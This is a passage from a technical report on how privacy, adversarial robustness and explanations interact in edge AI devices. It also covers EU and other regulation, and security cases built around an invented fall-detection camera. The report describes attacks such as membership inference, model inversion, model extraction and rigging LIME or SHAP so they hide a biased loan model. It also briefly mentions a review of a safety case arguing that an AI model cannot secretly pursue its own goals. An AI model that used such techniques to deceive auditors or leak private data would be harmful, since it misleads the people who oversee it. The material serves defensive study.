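The researchers' own attack did much better using only the explanations. The table gives the share of MobileNetV2's training pictures that this attack found at the same false-positive rate. "Hardened" means the researchers tuned an explanation method's settings to reduce leakage. For methods without settings, they clipped extreme values, removed weak ones and added noise.

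| Explanation | Default | Hardened | Default, privately trained model (ε = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 10.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Occlusion | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 45.4% | 14.2% | 41.8% |

The high figures deserve some suspicion. Ben Hmida and colleagues ran the attack with 20 random seeds and reported the best result. They also trained it on members from the target model's training data and non-members from a different image dataset. When both came from the same distribution, the attack found at most 0.5% of members, so it may have learned partly to tell the two datasets apart. The Anchors row also suggests this, because private training usually reduces membership inference far more than it does there.

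The researchers judged the usefulness of a hardened map by its stability, but the uninformative single-cell CAM also scored perfectly on that measure. Stability therefore doesn't show that a map is informative, and a developer who clips or blurs attributions should repeat the deletion and insertion tests. *TIER* (2026) instead adds a penalty during training to resist membership attacks guided by explanations.

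The success of attacks that use counterfactuals varies just as widely. Pawelczyk and colleagues identified training records by their distance from their counterfactuals, since training records tend to lie further from the model's decision boundary. According to Oksuz and colleagues, this attack found 5.1% of the training records in one credit dataset at a false-positive rate of 1%, but did little better than guessing on several other datasets. They also report that in *Explanations Leak* (2026), adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy on brain recordings from 58% to 77%.

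Many of these comparisons change the attack along with the explanation. To isolate the explanation's own contribution, Oksuz and colleagues recommend measuring

leakage from the explanation = success with outputs and explanation − success with outputs alone

with the same attacker, the same background data and the same number of queries. In one well-known attack, a version that used no explanations also beat the older methods by a wide margin.

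Explanations can also expose the user. Someone who knows the skin-check model's weights and intercepts the contributions 1.00, −0.60 and 0.40 can divide each contribution by its weight to recover the three pixels of the patient's photograph. Toma and Kikuchi proved that exact Shapley values allow this for linear regression. Luo and colleagues reconstructed private inputs from approximate Shapley values on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Differential privacy in training doesn't protect the patient's photograph, because it was never in the training data. A clinic that deletes photographs but keeps their heat maps may still be storing sensitive data, so it should encrypt the maps and delete them on a similar schedule.

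### Why robust models can leak more

Adversarial training aims to keep a model's predictions stable under small changes to any input, but it can enforce this only around the training records. An attacker can exploit this difference by running PGD on a candidate record and measuring how much of the model's confidence remains. If most of it does, the record was probably in the training data.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel:

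| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pictures | 95.0% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under attack, training pictures | 0% | 96.1% |
| Accuracy under attack, new pictures | 0% | 46.6% |
| Best membership inference accuracy | 57.4% | 75.7% |

Random guessing is right 50% of the time, so the attacker's advantage over guessing grew about 3.5 times. Song and colleagues tested six defences, three of them with certified robustness, and all six increased the risk. But they reported the attack's average accuracy, not its results at a low false-positive rate. They also used a wide network, and more capacity makes this kind of memorisation worse.

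More training data narrows the gap between a model's performance on training pictures and on new ones, which reduces the privacy leak. *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) cites a proof of this by Hayes and colleagues. A small model that memorises less should also be safer from membership inference. But the survey also cites evidence that training data is easier to reconstruct from smaller robust models.

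Reconstruction has become a dispute of its own. In model inversion, an attacker with the weights adjusts the output of an image generator until the model recognises a person from its training data. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, attacked face classifiers and had two other networks judge whether the generated faces matched the right people. The judges often disagreed about the same pictures:

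| Target model | Recognised by an ordinary judge | Recognised by an adversarially trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Strong adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% |

Adversarial training appears to halve the leak when measured with the ordinary judge, but to double it when measured with the robust judge. Smith and colleagues treat neither result as the truth. Each judge may be biased towards faces built from the features it relies on, and a test with human judges would be more informative.

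The same experiments showed that some privacy defences were weak. One of them, NegLS, had cut the attack's success rate to 10.5%, but the rate rose to 69.2% after the researchers changed the attack's loss function and raised its step size tenfold. When they used adapted attacks and the robust judge, a model's accuracy on clean and adversarial inputs predicted most of the variation in leakage, even for defences they had left out when fitting the prediction.

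*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) offers an explanation for why privacy defences can weaken robustness. Some defences protect faces by making the model rely on patterns that predict the right person but are invisible to people. These patterns don't help an attacker reconstruct a recognisable face, but they are easy to disturb. A method called AT-AT takes this approach to the extreme, and it cut the success of the standard face-reconstruction attack to 5.8% only by deliberately giving up robustness. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a practical defence can avoid this trade-off. They tested large networks with full access to the weights, so a model on a microcontroller may behave differently.

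Robustness may also make the model itself easier to steal. Duddu and colleagues cite evidence that surrogates of adversarially trained models are easier to build. They suspect that attackers learn more from each query because these models give similar answers for nearby inputs.

### What private training does to robustness and explanations

The clipping and noise in DP-SGD can leave the decision boundary less smooth and closer to the training records. The noise can also leave small weights on many pixels that should not matter. An attacker can make the effects of these weights add up by pushing every pixel in the harmful direction, as in the earlier linear model with 3,072 inputs.

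*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) concludes that privately trained models tend to be less robust. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how noise can cause this by changing which features a network learns. However, Duddu and colleagues cite work by Bu and Zhang in which suitable training settings produced private models that were also robust. Duddu and colleagues also warn that private training, like rounding, can mask gradients and make a model look more robust than it is.

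Private training can help against poisoned training data because it limits the influence of each record. If ε is 1 for one record, three poisoned records can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*³, or about 20, ignoring δ. For 10 records the factor is about 22,000, so the limit is useful only against a few records or with a very small ε. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses this connection to certify models against attackers who tamper with both the training data and the input. According to the paper, such guarantees may reduce accuracy and increase computing time.

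Training a model to be both private and robust takes far more time and memory, because DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each record and adversarial training makes altered copies of each record at every step. The developer also has to count those copies towards the record's privacy budget.

Privacy protection also changes attributions. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) found that explanations from private and ordinary models were largely uncorrelated. The private model's explanations could still be right, since the model may use different features. As with a quantized model, a developer should compute explanations on the private model that customers receive. An explanation computed only from that model keeps its privacy guarantee, but the guarantee does not cover an explanation that also draws on private reference records, for example to fill in hidden features.

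### Explanations made to mislead

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how a dishonest owner can deceive LIME and SHAP, a popular tool for estimating Shapley values. The artificial inputs that both use often look unlike real data. Suppose a loan app on a phone illegally rejects people from certain neighbourhoods. Its owner can add a small detector and a harmless second model:

*e*(*x*) = biased model(*x*) if *x* looks like a real applicant, otherwise harmless model(*x*)

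Every real applicant still gets the biased decision. The explanation tool mostly reaches the harmless model, and reports that income decided the matter.

Gradients can mislead in a similar way. If a heart monitor has two sensors, *a* and *b*, that always give the same reading, the owner could replace a score of 2*a* with −48*a* + 50*b*. Every patient would get the same score, but the gradient would now suggest that *a* counts strongly against an alarm. According to Duddu and colleagues, training with poisoned data can also produce misleading explanations. An outsider can sometimes craft an input that makes the model give both a wrong answer and an explanation the outsider chose.

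An auditor can make such tricks harder by changing inputs only in realistic ways. For the loan app, they could compare real applicants who are alike in everything except neighbourhood. Agreement between several explanation methods is weaker evidence, because the same detector may recognise the artificial inputs that each method uses.

Robust training helps against outsiders who change the input. If the gradient changes by at most *H* for each unit of change in the input, then

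‖∇*f*(*x* + δ) − ∇*f*(*x*)‖ ≤ *H*‖δ‖

Adversarial training tends to smooth the model, which lowers *H* and makes gradient maps steadier. The maps often become easier to read too. In Smith and colleagues' face classifiers, the gradients of adversarially trained models traced the eyes, nose and mouth. Such clear gradients may help an attacker reconstruct a face. They also don't protect against a dishonest owner, who can train the model to be both robust and biased.

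### Auditing a sealed model

An auditor who could read the loan app's code and weights would find the detector, but if the app runs inside a TEE with an encrypted model, the auditor sees only its answers. Defences against model extraction also hinder the audit. With a limit of one query a minute, an occlusion map of 197 forward passes takes more than three hours.

The maker does not have to publish the weights to solve this. It could let an auditor run tests inside the TEE:

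1. The auditor writes a test program, and the maker checks that it returns only agreed results, such as error rates for different groups.
2. A test device loads the encrypted model and the program into its TEE, with no limit on queries.
3. The device runs the tests with the same preprocessing, runtime and accelerator as the product on sale.
4. It signs a report containing the results and the hashes of the model, the program and the settings.
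5. The auditor buys ordinary devices without telling the maker, checks that they attest to the same hashes, and compares their answers on a sample of the test inputs.

The last step matters because a device might detect the audit, just as it might detect canaries. For a closer look, the auditor could inspect the decrypted model on an isolated computer at the maker's premises and leave with only written findings. The model inspected must be the converted 8-bit version, and CertiK's demonstration showed why it must also run on the same type of hardware as the customer's.

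A test program that returns gradients to auditors could leak the model's weights, so the maker has to limit both the results and who sees them. Oksuz and colleagues also recommend restricting auditors' privileges. A single audit key that opens every device would be as attractive to an intruder as Verkada's "Super Admin" account. A stolen key would do less damage if it worked only on designated test devices.

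### Predicting and testing combinations

Duddu and colleagues trace many of these interactions to overfitting and memorisation. They list the factors that rise or fall with each defence and each risk. If a factor rises with both a defence and a risk, or falls with both, the defence probably increases that risk. For example, their method predicts a conflict between adversarial training and privacy, because adversarial training widens the difference between a model's behaviour on training records and on new ones, which makes membership inference work better. Differential privacy narrows this difference and reduces the risk of membership inference.

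Most of the predictions agreed with published results. The method works best as a list of what to test, because it does not estimate the size of an effect and someone has to judge which factors matter most when they conflict.

Robustness and privacy protections can also interfere with methods for identifying stolen models. Some owners identify copies using adversarial examples that fool both the original and the copy, but these are less effective when the model is made robust. Many watermarks depend on the model memorising unusual examples, which private training is designed to limit.

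*Amulet: a Python Library for Assessing Interactions Among ML Defenses and Risks* (2025) provides tools for testing these interactions. It is unrelated to the scheme of the same name that disguises weights. The paper distinguishes between defences that weaken each other when combined and a single defence that worsens some other risk. According to the paper, the underlying factors still lack a comprehensive evaluation.

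Compressing a model for an edge device can also affect these protections. Private training, adversarial training, quantization and hardened explanations can each be used or left out, which gives 16 combinations. A manufacturer can't study every combination in depth, but it can run all the privacy, robustness and explanation tests on the final version of the model. If a test fails, the manufacturer can repeat the tests with one measure removed at a time to find the cause.

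| Pair | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient explanations and secret weights | Conflict | gradients reveal weights directly in simple models and save queries in others |
| Counterfactuals and secret models | Conflict | they mark the decision boundary |
| Counterfactuals and robustness | Conflict | they can show an attacker how to change the answer |
| Explanations and privacy of training data | Conflict, size unsettled | maps differ for training records, but the strongest results have doubtful test conditions |
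| Explanations and privacy of the user's input | Conflict | stored attributions can reveal the input |
| Adversarial training and membership privacy | Conflict | the model is steadier around its training records |
| Adversarial training and protection from reconstruction | Unsettled | the result depends on the judge |
| Private training and resistance to adversarial examples | Unsettled | noise often harms robustness, but training settings matter |
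| Private training and resistance to poisoned data | Help, within limits | each record has limited influence |
| Private training and explanations | Unsettled | explanations change, but may still be faithful |
| Adversarial training and steady attributions | Help | smoother models have steadier gradients |
| Robustness and fingerprints for proving ownership | Conflict | some fingerprints need a model that is easy to fool |
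| Sealed models and audits | Conflict, partly avoidable | auditors can run attested tests or inspect the weights under supervision |

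## What laws and standards require

EU law requires makers and operators of many edge devices to keep records, explain decisions, protect personal data and defend against attacks. It states these duties mostly in general terms, such as "appropriate" and "meaningful". The main laws are the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Cyber Resilience Act. As of December 2026, the GDPR applies in full, the Cyber Resilience Act applies in part, and the strictest duties in the AI Act will not apply for at least another year.

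### Which edge products are high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, hiring or identifying people at a distance, although there are exceptions for minor tasks. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under a safety law in Annex I and needs assessment by an outside body.

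The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, narrowed the product route. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An outside assessment no longer counts if the product needs it solely for risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference. This matters for edge devices because almost anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth is radio equipment.

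| Product | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-check app | yes, from August 2028 | medical software for diagnosis, which needs an outside assessment |
| Camera that identifies passers-by | yes, from December 2027 | remote biometric identification |
| Phone that unlocks by face | no | only confirms that the user is the owner |
| Loan app | yes, from December 2027 | assesses creditworthiness |
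| Car that reads traffic signs | under vehicle law instead | the AI Act leaves the detailed duties to vehicle rules |
| Fall pendant, not sold as a medical device | probably not | any outside assessment would concern radio, privacy or network security |

The pendant's fall detector is a safety component because its purpose is to reduce a risk to health. It probably avoids being classified as high-risk only because of the new rule on outside assessments. The same pendant could become high-risk if its maker sold it as a medical device, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

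### The timetable

The duties for Annex III uses start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for Annex I products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The dates were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the requested standards, on quality management.

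Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She considers the high-risk duties excessive and argues that the EU only gave itself more time.

The delay also favours old designs. If a maker sells the first unit of a camera in November 2027, it can keep selling identical cameras without meeting the high-risk duties. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, so a maker may put off a redesign that would make the model more robust. How long the exemption lasts will depend on whether regulators treat retraining or heavier quantization as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

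### Records, instructions and human control

The Omnibus left Articles 12 to 15 of the AI Act unchanged. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the whole act with the amendments marked.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to allow "the automatic recording of events". The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article does not require a record of every forward pass. Makers and operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The pendant's memory has room for about eight short summaries a day over six months. If the pendant were high-risk, that would be enough to log alarms and near misses, but the full recordings would have to go to a server.

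Article 13 requires the maker to give the operator enough information to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the maker tested, and the known circumstances that could reduce them. For the pendant, those circumstances would include hard landings in chairs. Information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable", so the article does not oblige a maker to provide heat maps.

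Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. These overseers must be able to override or disregard an output, stop the system, and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

### Resistance to attack

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Where appropriate, a maker must take measures against poisoned training data, attacks on confidentiality, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" (adversarial examples). The maker has to work out how much resistance to these examples is appropriate.

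The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most connected hardware and software, whether or not it contains AI. Its design requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025) reproduces these requirements, which include selling products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and with secure default settings. Manufacturers must also provide security updates, usually for at least five years.

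The first of these duties is hard to apply to a neural network, because researchers can find adversarial examples for practically any image classifier. The act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an attacker could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". The stickers that rarely hid signs from commercial cars might not meet that definition, but the posters that imitated signs probably would. Cars have their own rules, but a maker of security cameras has to make the same judgment about attacks on its products.

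Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It must still meet the article's accuracy and robustness requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices, so this provision does not apply to the skin-check app.

The reporting duties already apply. Since 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. For an exploited vulnerability, the maker has three deadlines:

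1. an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it
2. a fuller notification within 72 hours
3. a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

Makers file these reports through the Single Reporting Platform, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers products sold before the act, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that it continues after a maker stops supporting a product. But makers do not have to search their old products for flaws. A maker that learned of a breach through a call from a news outlet, as Verkada did, would have 24 hours from that call to report it. Researchers who extract a model from their own phone do not trigger the duty, because nobody has attacked a system without its owner's permission.

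Radio equipment has had its own security rules since 1 August 2025. Internet-connected devices must not harm the network, and devices that handle personal data must protect that data. The privacy rule covers wearables even if they never connect to the internet. These rules do not apply to medical devices.

EU law requires medical device software to be developed to the state of the art, including in information security, and an outside body checks the riskier devices. Vehicle makers must follow UN Regulation No. 155, which requires a system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and No. 156, which covers software updates. Regulation No. 155 concentrates on attacks on a car's electronics and connections, so a printed sign meant to fool the car's camera is a borderline case.

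### Explanations owed to a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where such a decision is allowed, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and, usually, for a human to review it. The EU Court of Justice ruled in SCHUFA (2023) that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

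In *Automated credit assessment* (case C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU explained what "meaningful information" requires. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the assessment used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but a counterfactual, which shows whether different data would have changed the result, may be appropriate.

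The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". If a loan app uses an 8-bit model on the phone, an explanation computed on the full-precision version may not meet this requirement, since Rabbi and colleagues found that explanations of the two versions can highlight different things. The lender can keep the model's weights in a TEE, because an applicant needs the reasons for the decision, not the model.

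A company cannot refuse to give an explanation simply by calling it a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides case by case how much the person may see. Makers of sealed models therefore have a reason to prepare for supervised inspections.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22, it also applies when a human made the decision with the AI's help. It covers only Annex III uses, so it helps a rejected loan applicant but not a user of the skin-check app. The article formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so people probably cannot use the right before then.

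### When a model counts as personal data

If someone can recover personal data from a model's weights, the GDPR may apply to the model itself. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, set out a test for whether a model is anonymous. The likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining such data through queries, must be "insignificant for any data subject", taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The opinion guides the authorities, which still judge each case.

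Because the requirement applies "for any data subject", an attack's low average accuracy is a poor defence, as a few people may still be easy to identify. The board also warns that passing a test against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". It accepts differential privacy and measures against overfitting as evidence, but neither is sufficient alone.

The test is harder for edge models to pass. The board distinguishes between a model that only employees can reach and a public one, which unknown people can attack with unknown methods. A model copied onto thousands of devices is much closer to the public one. The assessment must also consider direct access to the model, so hiding the scores from users is not enough.

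If the model is not anonymous, each copy on a customer's device may contain personal data. Someone whose photograph was in the training data could ask the maker to delete it, and the maker might then have to update every device. This would be hard because some devices rarely connect, and quantization can undo the small changes that machine unlearning makes. Training an anonymous model is likely to be easier than correcting every copy later.

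The EU may still change these rules. The Council of the EU announced in October that the member states had agreed their position on a separate reform of data law (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The member states want to keep the current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing GDPR applies for now.

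### Standards and guidance

Standards are meant to turn legal terms like "appropriate" into engineering tasks. A maker that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal duty it covers. The AI Act's cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still in development in October 2026.

Makers can meanwhile use EN 304 223, a baseline standard for AI security from the European standards body ETSI. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. For example, developers should check that outputs do not let users reverse-engineer the model or its training data. This is a concern for any device that displays gradients or exact counterfactuals. Following the standard does not create a legal presumption that a product complies with the AI Act.

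The US standards institute NIST published two voluntary guides in March 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, which helps makers and auditors use terms such as "evasion" and "poisoning" consistently. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* explains why ε means little without the unit it protects, and why a software error can break a guarantee that is mathematically correct. The guide does not set a maximum ε.

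### The United States and South Korea

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the AI Act, so legal duties depend on the product. Since 2023, makers of connected medical devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses data poisoning, model theft and evasion. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal advice on vehicle cybersecurity is not binding.

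US credit law entitles rejected loan applicants to the specific main reasons for the decision, whether or not the lender used AI. This right is narrower than the European ones but older and simpler to use. For most consumer devices, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive security practices, though it usually does so after a security failure, as with Verkada.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, well before the EU's high-risk duties, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act covers "high-impact" AI, including medical devices, loan screening and transport. Operators must manage risks, keep documents, provide human oversight, and explain results and their main criteria as far as is technically feasible. That condition could excuse operators whose microcontrollers cannot compute an explanation, whereas the EU court did not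 mention device limits in its ruling. A separate Korean privacy law has let people ask for explanations of fully automated decisions since 2024.

### Should the law set numbers?

None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy under adversarial attack, a maximum ε or a minimum faithfulness score, although lawmakers do set numerical thresholds elsewhere. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. EU rules for speed assistance in cars require the system to show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a road test, but that test involves no attacker.

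With a fixed threshold, a small company would know when it has done enough, and a regulator could reject a weak product without a long dispute about what "appropriate" means. A threshold would also stop companies from advertising differential privacy with an ε so large that it guarantees almost nothing. Without a threshold, a company that spends money on robustness competes with others that have only written a confident risk assessment.

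Numerical requirements are a problem because the numbers depend heavily on how someone measures them. Suppose the law required 50% accuracy under attack. Costa and Pinto's 8-bit classifier would pass easily if its maker ran the Square Attack on it directly, but fail if the maker ran the attack on the full-precision version first. Under a privacy limit of ε = 1 per record, someone with eight photographs in the training data could still have a total ε of 8. A heat map that looks the same for every picture would meet a stability threshold for explanations.

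A high threshold could also make products worse, because certified training against larger changes reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures so much. Any number in a law would soon be out of date, since researchers broke ArrowCloak after only about a year.

These objections are strong against a single threshold for all devices, but weaker against a fixed way of measuring. Article 15 already requires makers to declare their systems' accuracy and the Commission to encourage common benchmarks. Standards could also require every maker to report the compressed model's results under named attacks adapted to its defences, along with the attacker's budget and ε per person. Where harm is easy to count, regulators could then set minimum scores for particular products, such as the share of staged falls that a pendant must detect.

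## Building a security case for one device

A security case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product meets stated security claims against stated attackers. A maker can use it to justify the level of protection it considers "appropriate", a word the law leaves open. The maker starts with a broad claim, such as "strangers cannot copy this camera's model", and divides it into narrower ones until test results or other evidence can support each one directly. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a laboratory's failure to extract the weights from one camera is evidence about the other cameras only if they have the same chip, software and settings.

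### From reactor fires to car software

The practice of building a security case comes from safety engineering. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces safety cases to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Safety cases are now common in rail, aviation, defence and medicine.

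Carmakers use the same method for security. *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) defines a cybersecurity case as a "structured argument supported by evidence to state that risks are not unreasonable". A claim can include reasons for accepting a risk, so a maker may leave some risks in place if it says so. *Towards an ISO/SAE 21434 vehicle cybersecurity case* (Ruddle, Devaraj and Wooderson, 2023) outlines a case for a whole vehicle and notes that its structure could also suit a single component.

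The people who check a security case should not depend on those who wrote it. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) proposes independence rules that become stricter as the risk grows. At the middle of three levels, the assessor must not report to the same direct superior as the developers. At the highest level, the assessor must also be independent of the developers' department in management, resources and the authority to release the product.

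### The problem of confirmation bias

People arguing that a product is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Britain's Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case before one of them crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the case missed the key dangers and called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

The best-known critic of the method is Nancy Leveson, who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In *NYTimes* (2014), an email to a mailing list on system safety, she argued that a prescribed process avoids the bias because the maker does not choose which information to give the regulator. This is a good argument for fixed tests of known dangers, but it is weaker for attacks on AI models, because a fixed process covers only the attacks its designers knew about.

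Supporters usually reply that the developers should look for objections themselves and record them. Hawkins applies this to an insulin pump. The first version of the case covers low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The developers then ask how the argument could be wrong, and find that earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions to their materials. They add this hazard and record the objection so that a reviewer can see how they dealt with it.

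Engineers call objections to a security case defeaters. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until its developers refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining doubt. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends writing a counter-case, which argues that the main claim is false.

Outside reviewers can find assumptions that the developers missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Part of the argument assumed that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers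 in 2024 without anyone acting secretly.

That review shows that outsiders can improve an argument, but not that safety cases make products safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins all work on the method, but in *Safety Cases* they call the evidence for its value poor and consider the criticism about confirmation bias credible. A maker should therefore spend most of its effort on the tests, and use the case to find which tests are missing.

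### A camera with one second to decide

This section uses an invented example, a camera that detects falls in care-home bedrooms. All figures, including the test results, are illustrative. The maker has sold 10,000 units with the same 8-bit model, which runs entirely inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A forward pass takes 50 milliseconds and uses 10 millijoules. The camera analyses ten frames a second and raises an alarm if at least two of five consecutive frames show a fall. Carers must receive the alarm within one second.

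Each resident falls twice a year on average, so there are 20,000 falls a year across all the cameras. The model detects 95% of these falls and misses the other 1,000. Each camera also raises one false alarm a month.

The time limit determines which checks and explanations the camera can run before the alarm:

| Task | Forward passes | Computing time | Energy | When it can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
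| Fall decision | 5 | 0.25 seconds | 0.05 joules | before the alarm |
| Single-pass heat map (CAM) | none extra | almost none | almost none | with the alarm |
| Occlusion map, 196 patches | 196 | 9.8 seconds | 1.96 joules | after the alarm |
| Randomised smoothing, 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 50 seconds | 10 joules | too late for the alarm |

The camera can run 20 passes a second and needs ten of them to monitor the room. Computing an occlusion map at full speed would interrupt monitoring for almost ten seconds, while a resident might be trying to get up. Computing it with only the ten spare passes per second takes 19.6 seconds, which is soon enough for someone who investigates the alarm later. Energy use matters little because the camera runs on mains power.

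Using fewer noisy copies would make the smoothing check faster but weaken its guarantee. At the noise level from the earlier smoothing example, the 20 passes that fit into a second would certify changes up to a length of only 0.14, compared with 0.62 for 1,000 passes. Sen and Dasgupta suggest moving heavy protections from sensors to a more powerful gateway nearby. To fit 1,000 passes into a second, a gateway in the care home would have to complete each one in less than a millisecond, and it would need to receive the picture from the bedroom. The certificate would still not cover a printed pattern.

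### Three questions about a stolen camera

Oesch and colleagues recommend designing defences around three questions:

- What can an attacker obtain from a single device?
- What does that allow the attacker to do to other devices?
- How can defenders detect unauthorised changes and recover from them?

A thief who takes one of these cameras gets an encrypted model file, the camera's credentials and as many answers from the model as they like. If the thief feeds pictures directly into the chip and reads one alarm decision every half second, collecting 50,000 answers takes about seven hours. Huckelberry and colleagues trained useful surrogates of small image classifiers with that many answers. The maker therefore does not claim that the model is impossible to imitate.

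The stolen camera's credentials don't work on the other 9,999 cameras, because each has its own. But all the cameras run the same model, so a pattern that fools the stolen one will probably fool the others too. The maker could give each camera a slightly different model, but when Zhang and colleagues tested VeilNN, even separately retrained models resisted only 30–44% of attacks developed on another copy. VeilNN resisted more, but if its 3-point loss of accuracy applied to fall detection, the cameras would miss another 600 falls a year.

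Even the 1-point loss that Zhang and colleagues report for BMO would mean about 200 more missed falls. The maker keeps one model for now and assumes that an attack on one camera works on all of them.

To detect changes, the maker's server requests an attestation from each camera every day and sends it 20 new canaries, which are test pictures with known answers. If someone has altered a model so that it gets 5% of such pictures wrong, the canaries have a 64% chance of exposing the change on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. They would miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger. An attacker who has copied the model also knows the correct answers, as Oesch and colleagues point out.

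A signed update can restore the approved model. The maker sends each update to 100 cameras first, because a faulty update could disable all 10,000. This reveals crashes and a surge in false alarms. But only about four falls a week happen in front of those 100 cameras, too few to show whether the new model misses more falls than the old one, so the maker has to test that with staged falls before the release.

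### The claim about weights

> An attacker who has one camera for five days and can measure its power use and electromagnetic emissions, but does not open the chip's package, cannot recover a complete layer of the model's weights.

At 20 passes a second, the attacker can record 1.73 million passes a day, or 8.64 million in five days. An outside laboratory recorded 10 million passes and failed to recover a complete layer. Its test therefore covers the stated five-day limit, but not an attacker who keeps the camera for a month and records 52 million passes.

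Five stolen cameras would yield 43 million recordings in five days, and the attacker could combine the recordings because the cameras have identical weights. The maker accepts this risk and states it in the security case, but could instead pay for a longer test.

### The claim about training data

> Even an attacker who has the weights can find, on average, at most 27 of the 500 residents in the training data while wrongly flagging one outsider in 1,000.

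The attacker in this claim already has the weights, so the claim still holds if the previous one fails. Its limit comes from differential privacy with an ε of 4 per resident. Each resident contributed 40 recordings, so an ε of 4 per recording could have meant an ε as high as 160 per resident.

The maker compared several values of ε, with a negligible δ:

| ε per resident | Training residents an attack could find, out of 500 | Falls detected | Missed falls a year |
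|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 88% | 2,400 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 93% | 1,400 |
| 4 | 27 | 95% | 1,000 |
| 8 | practically all | 95.4% | 920 |
| No differential privacy | no limit | 95.5% | 900 |

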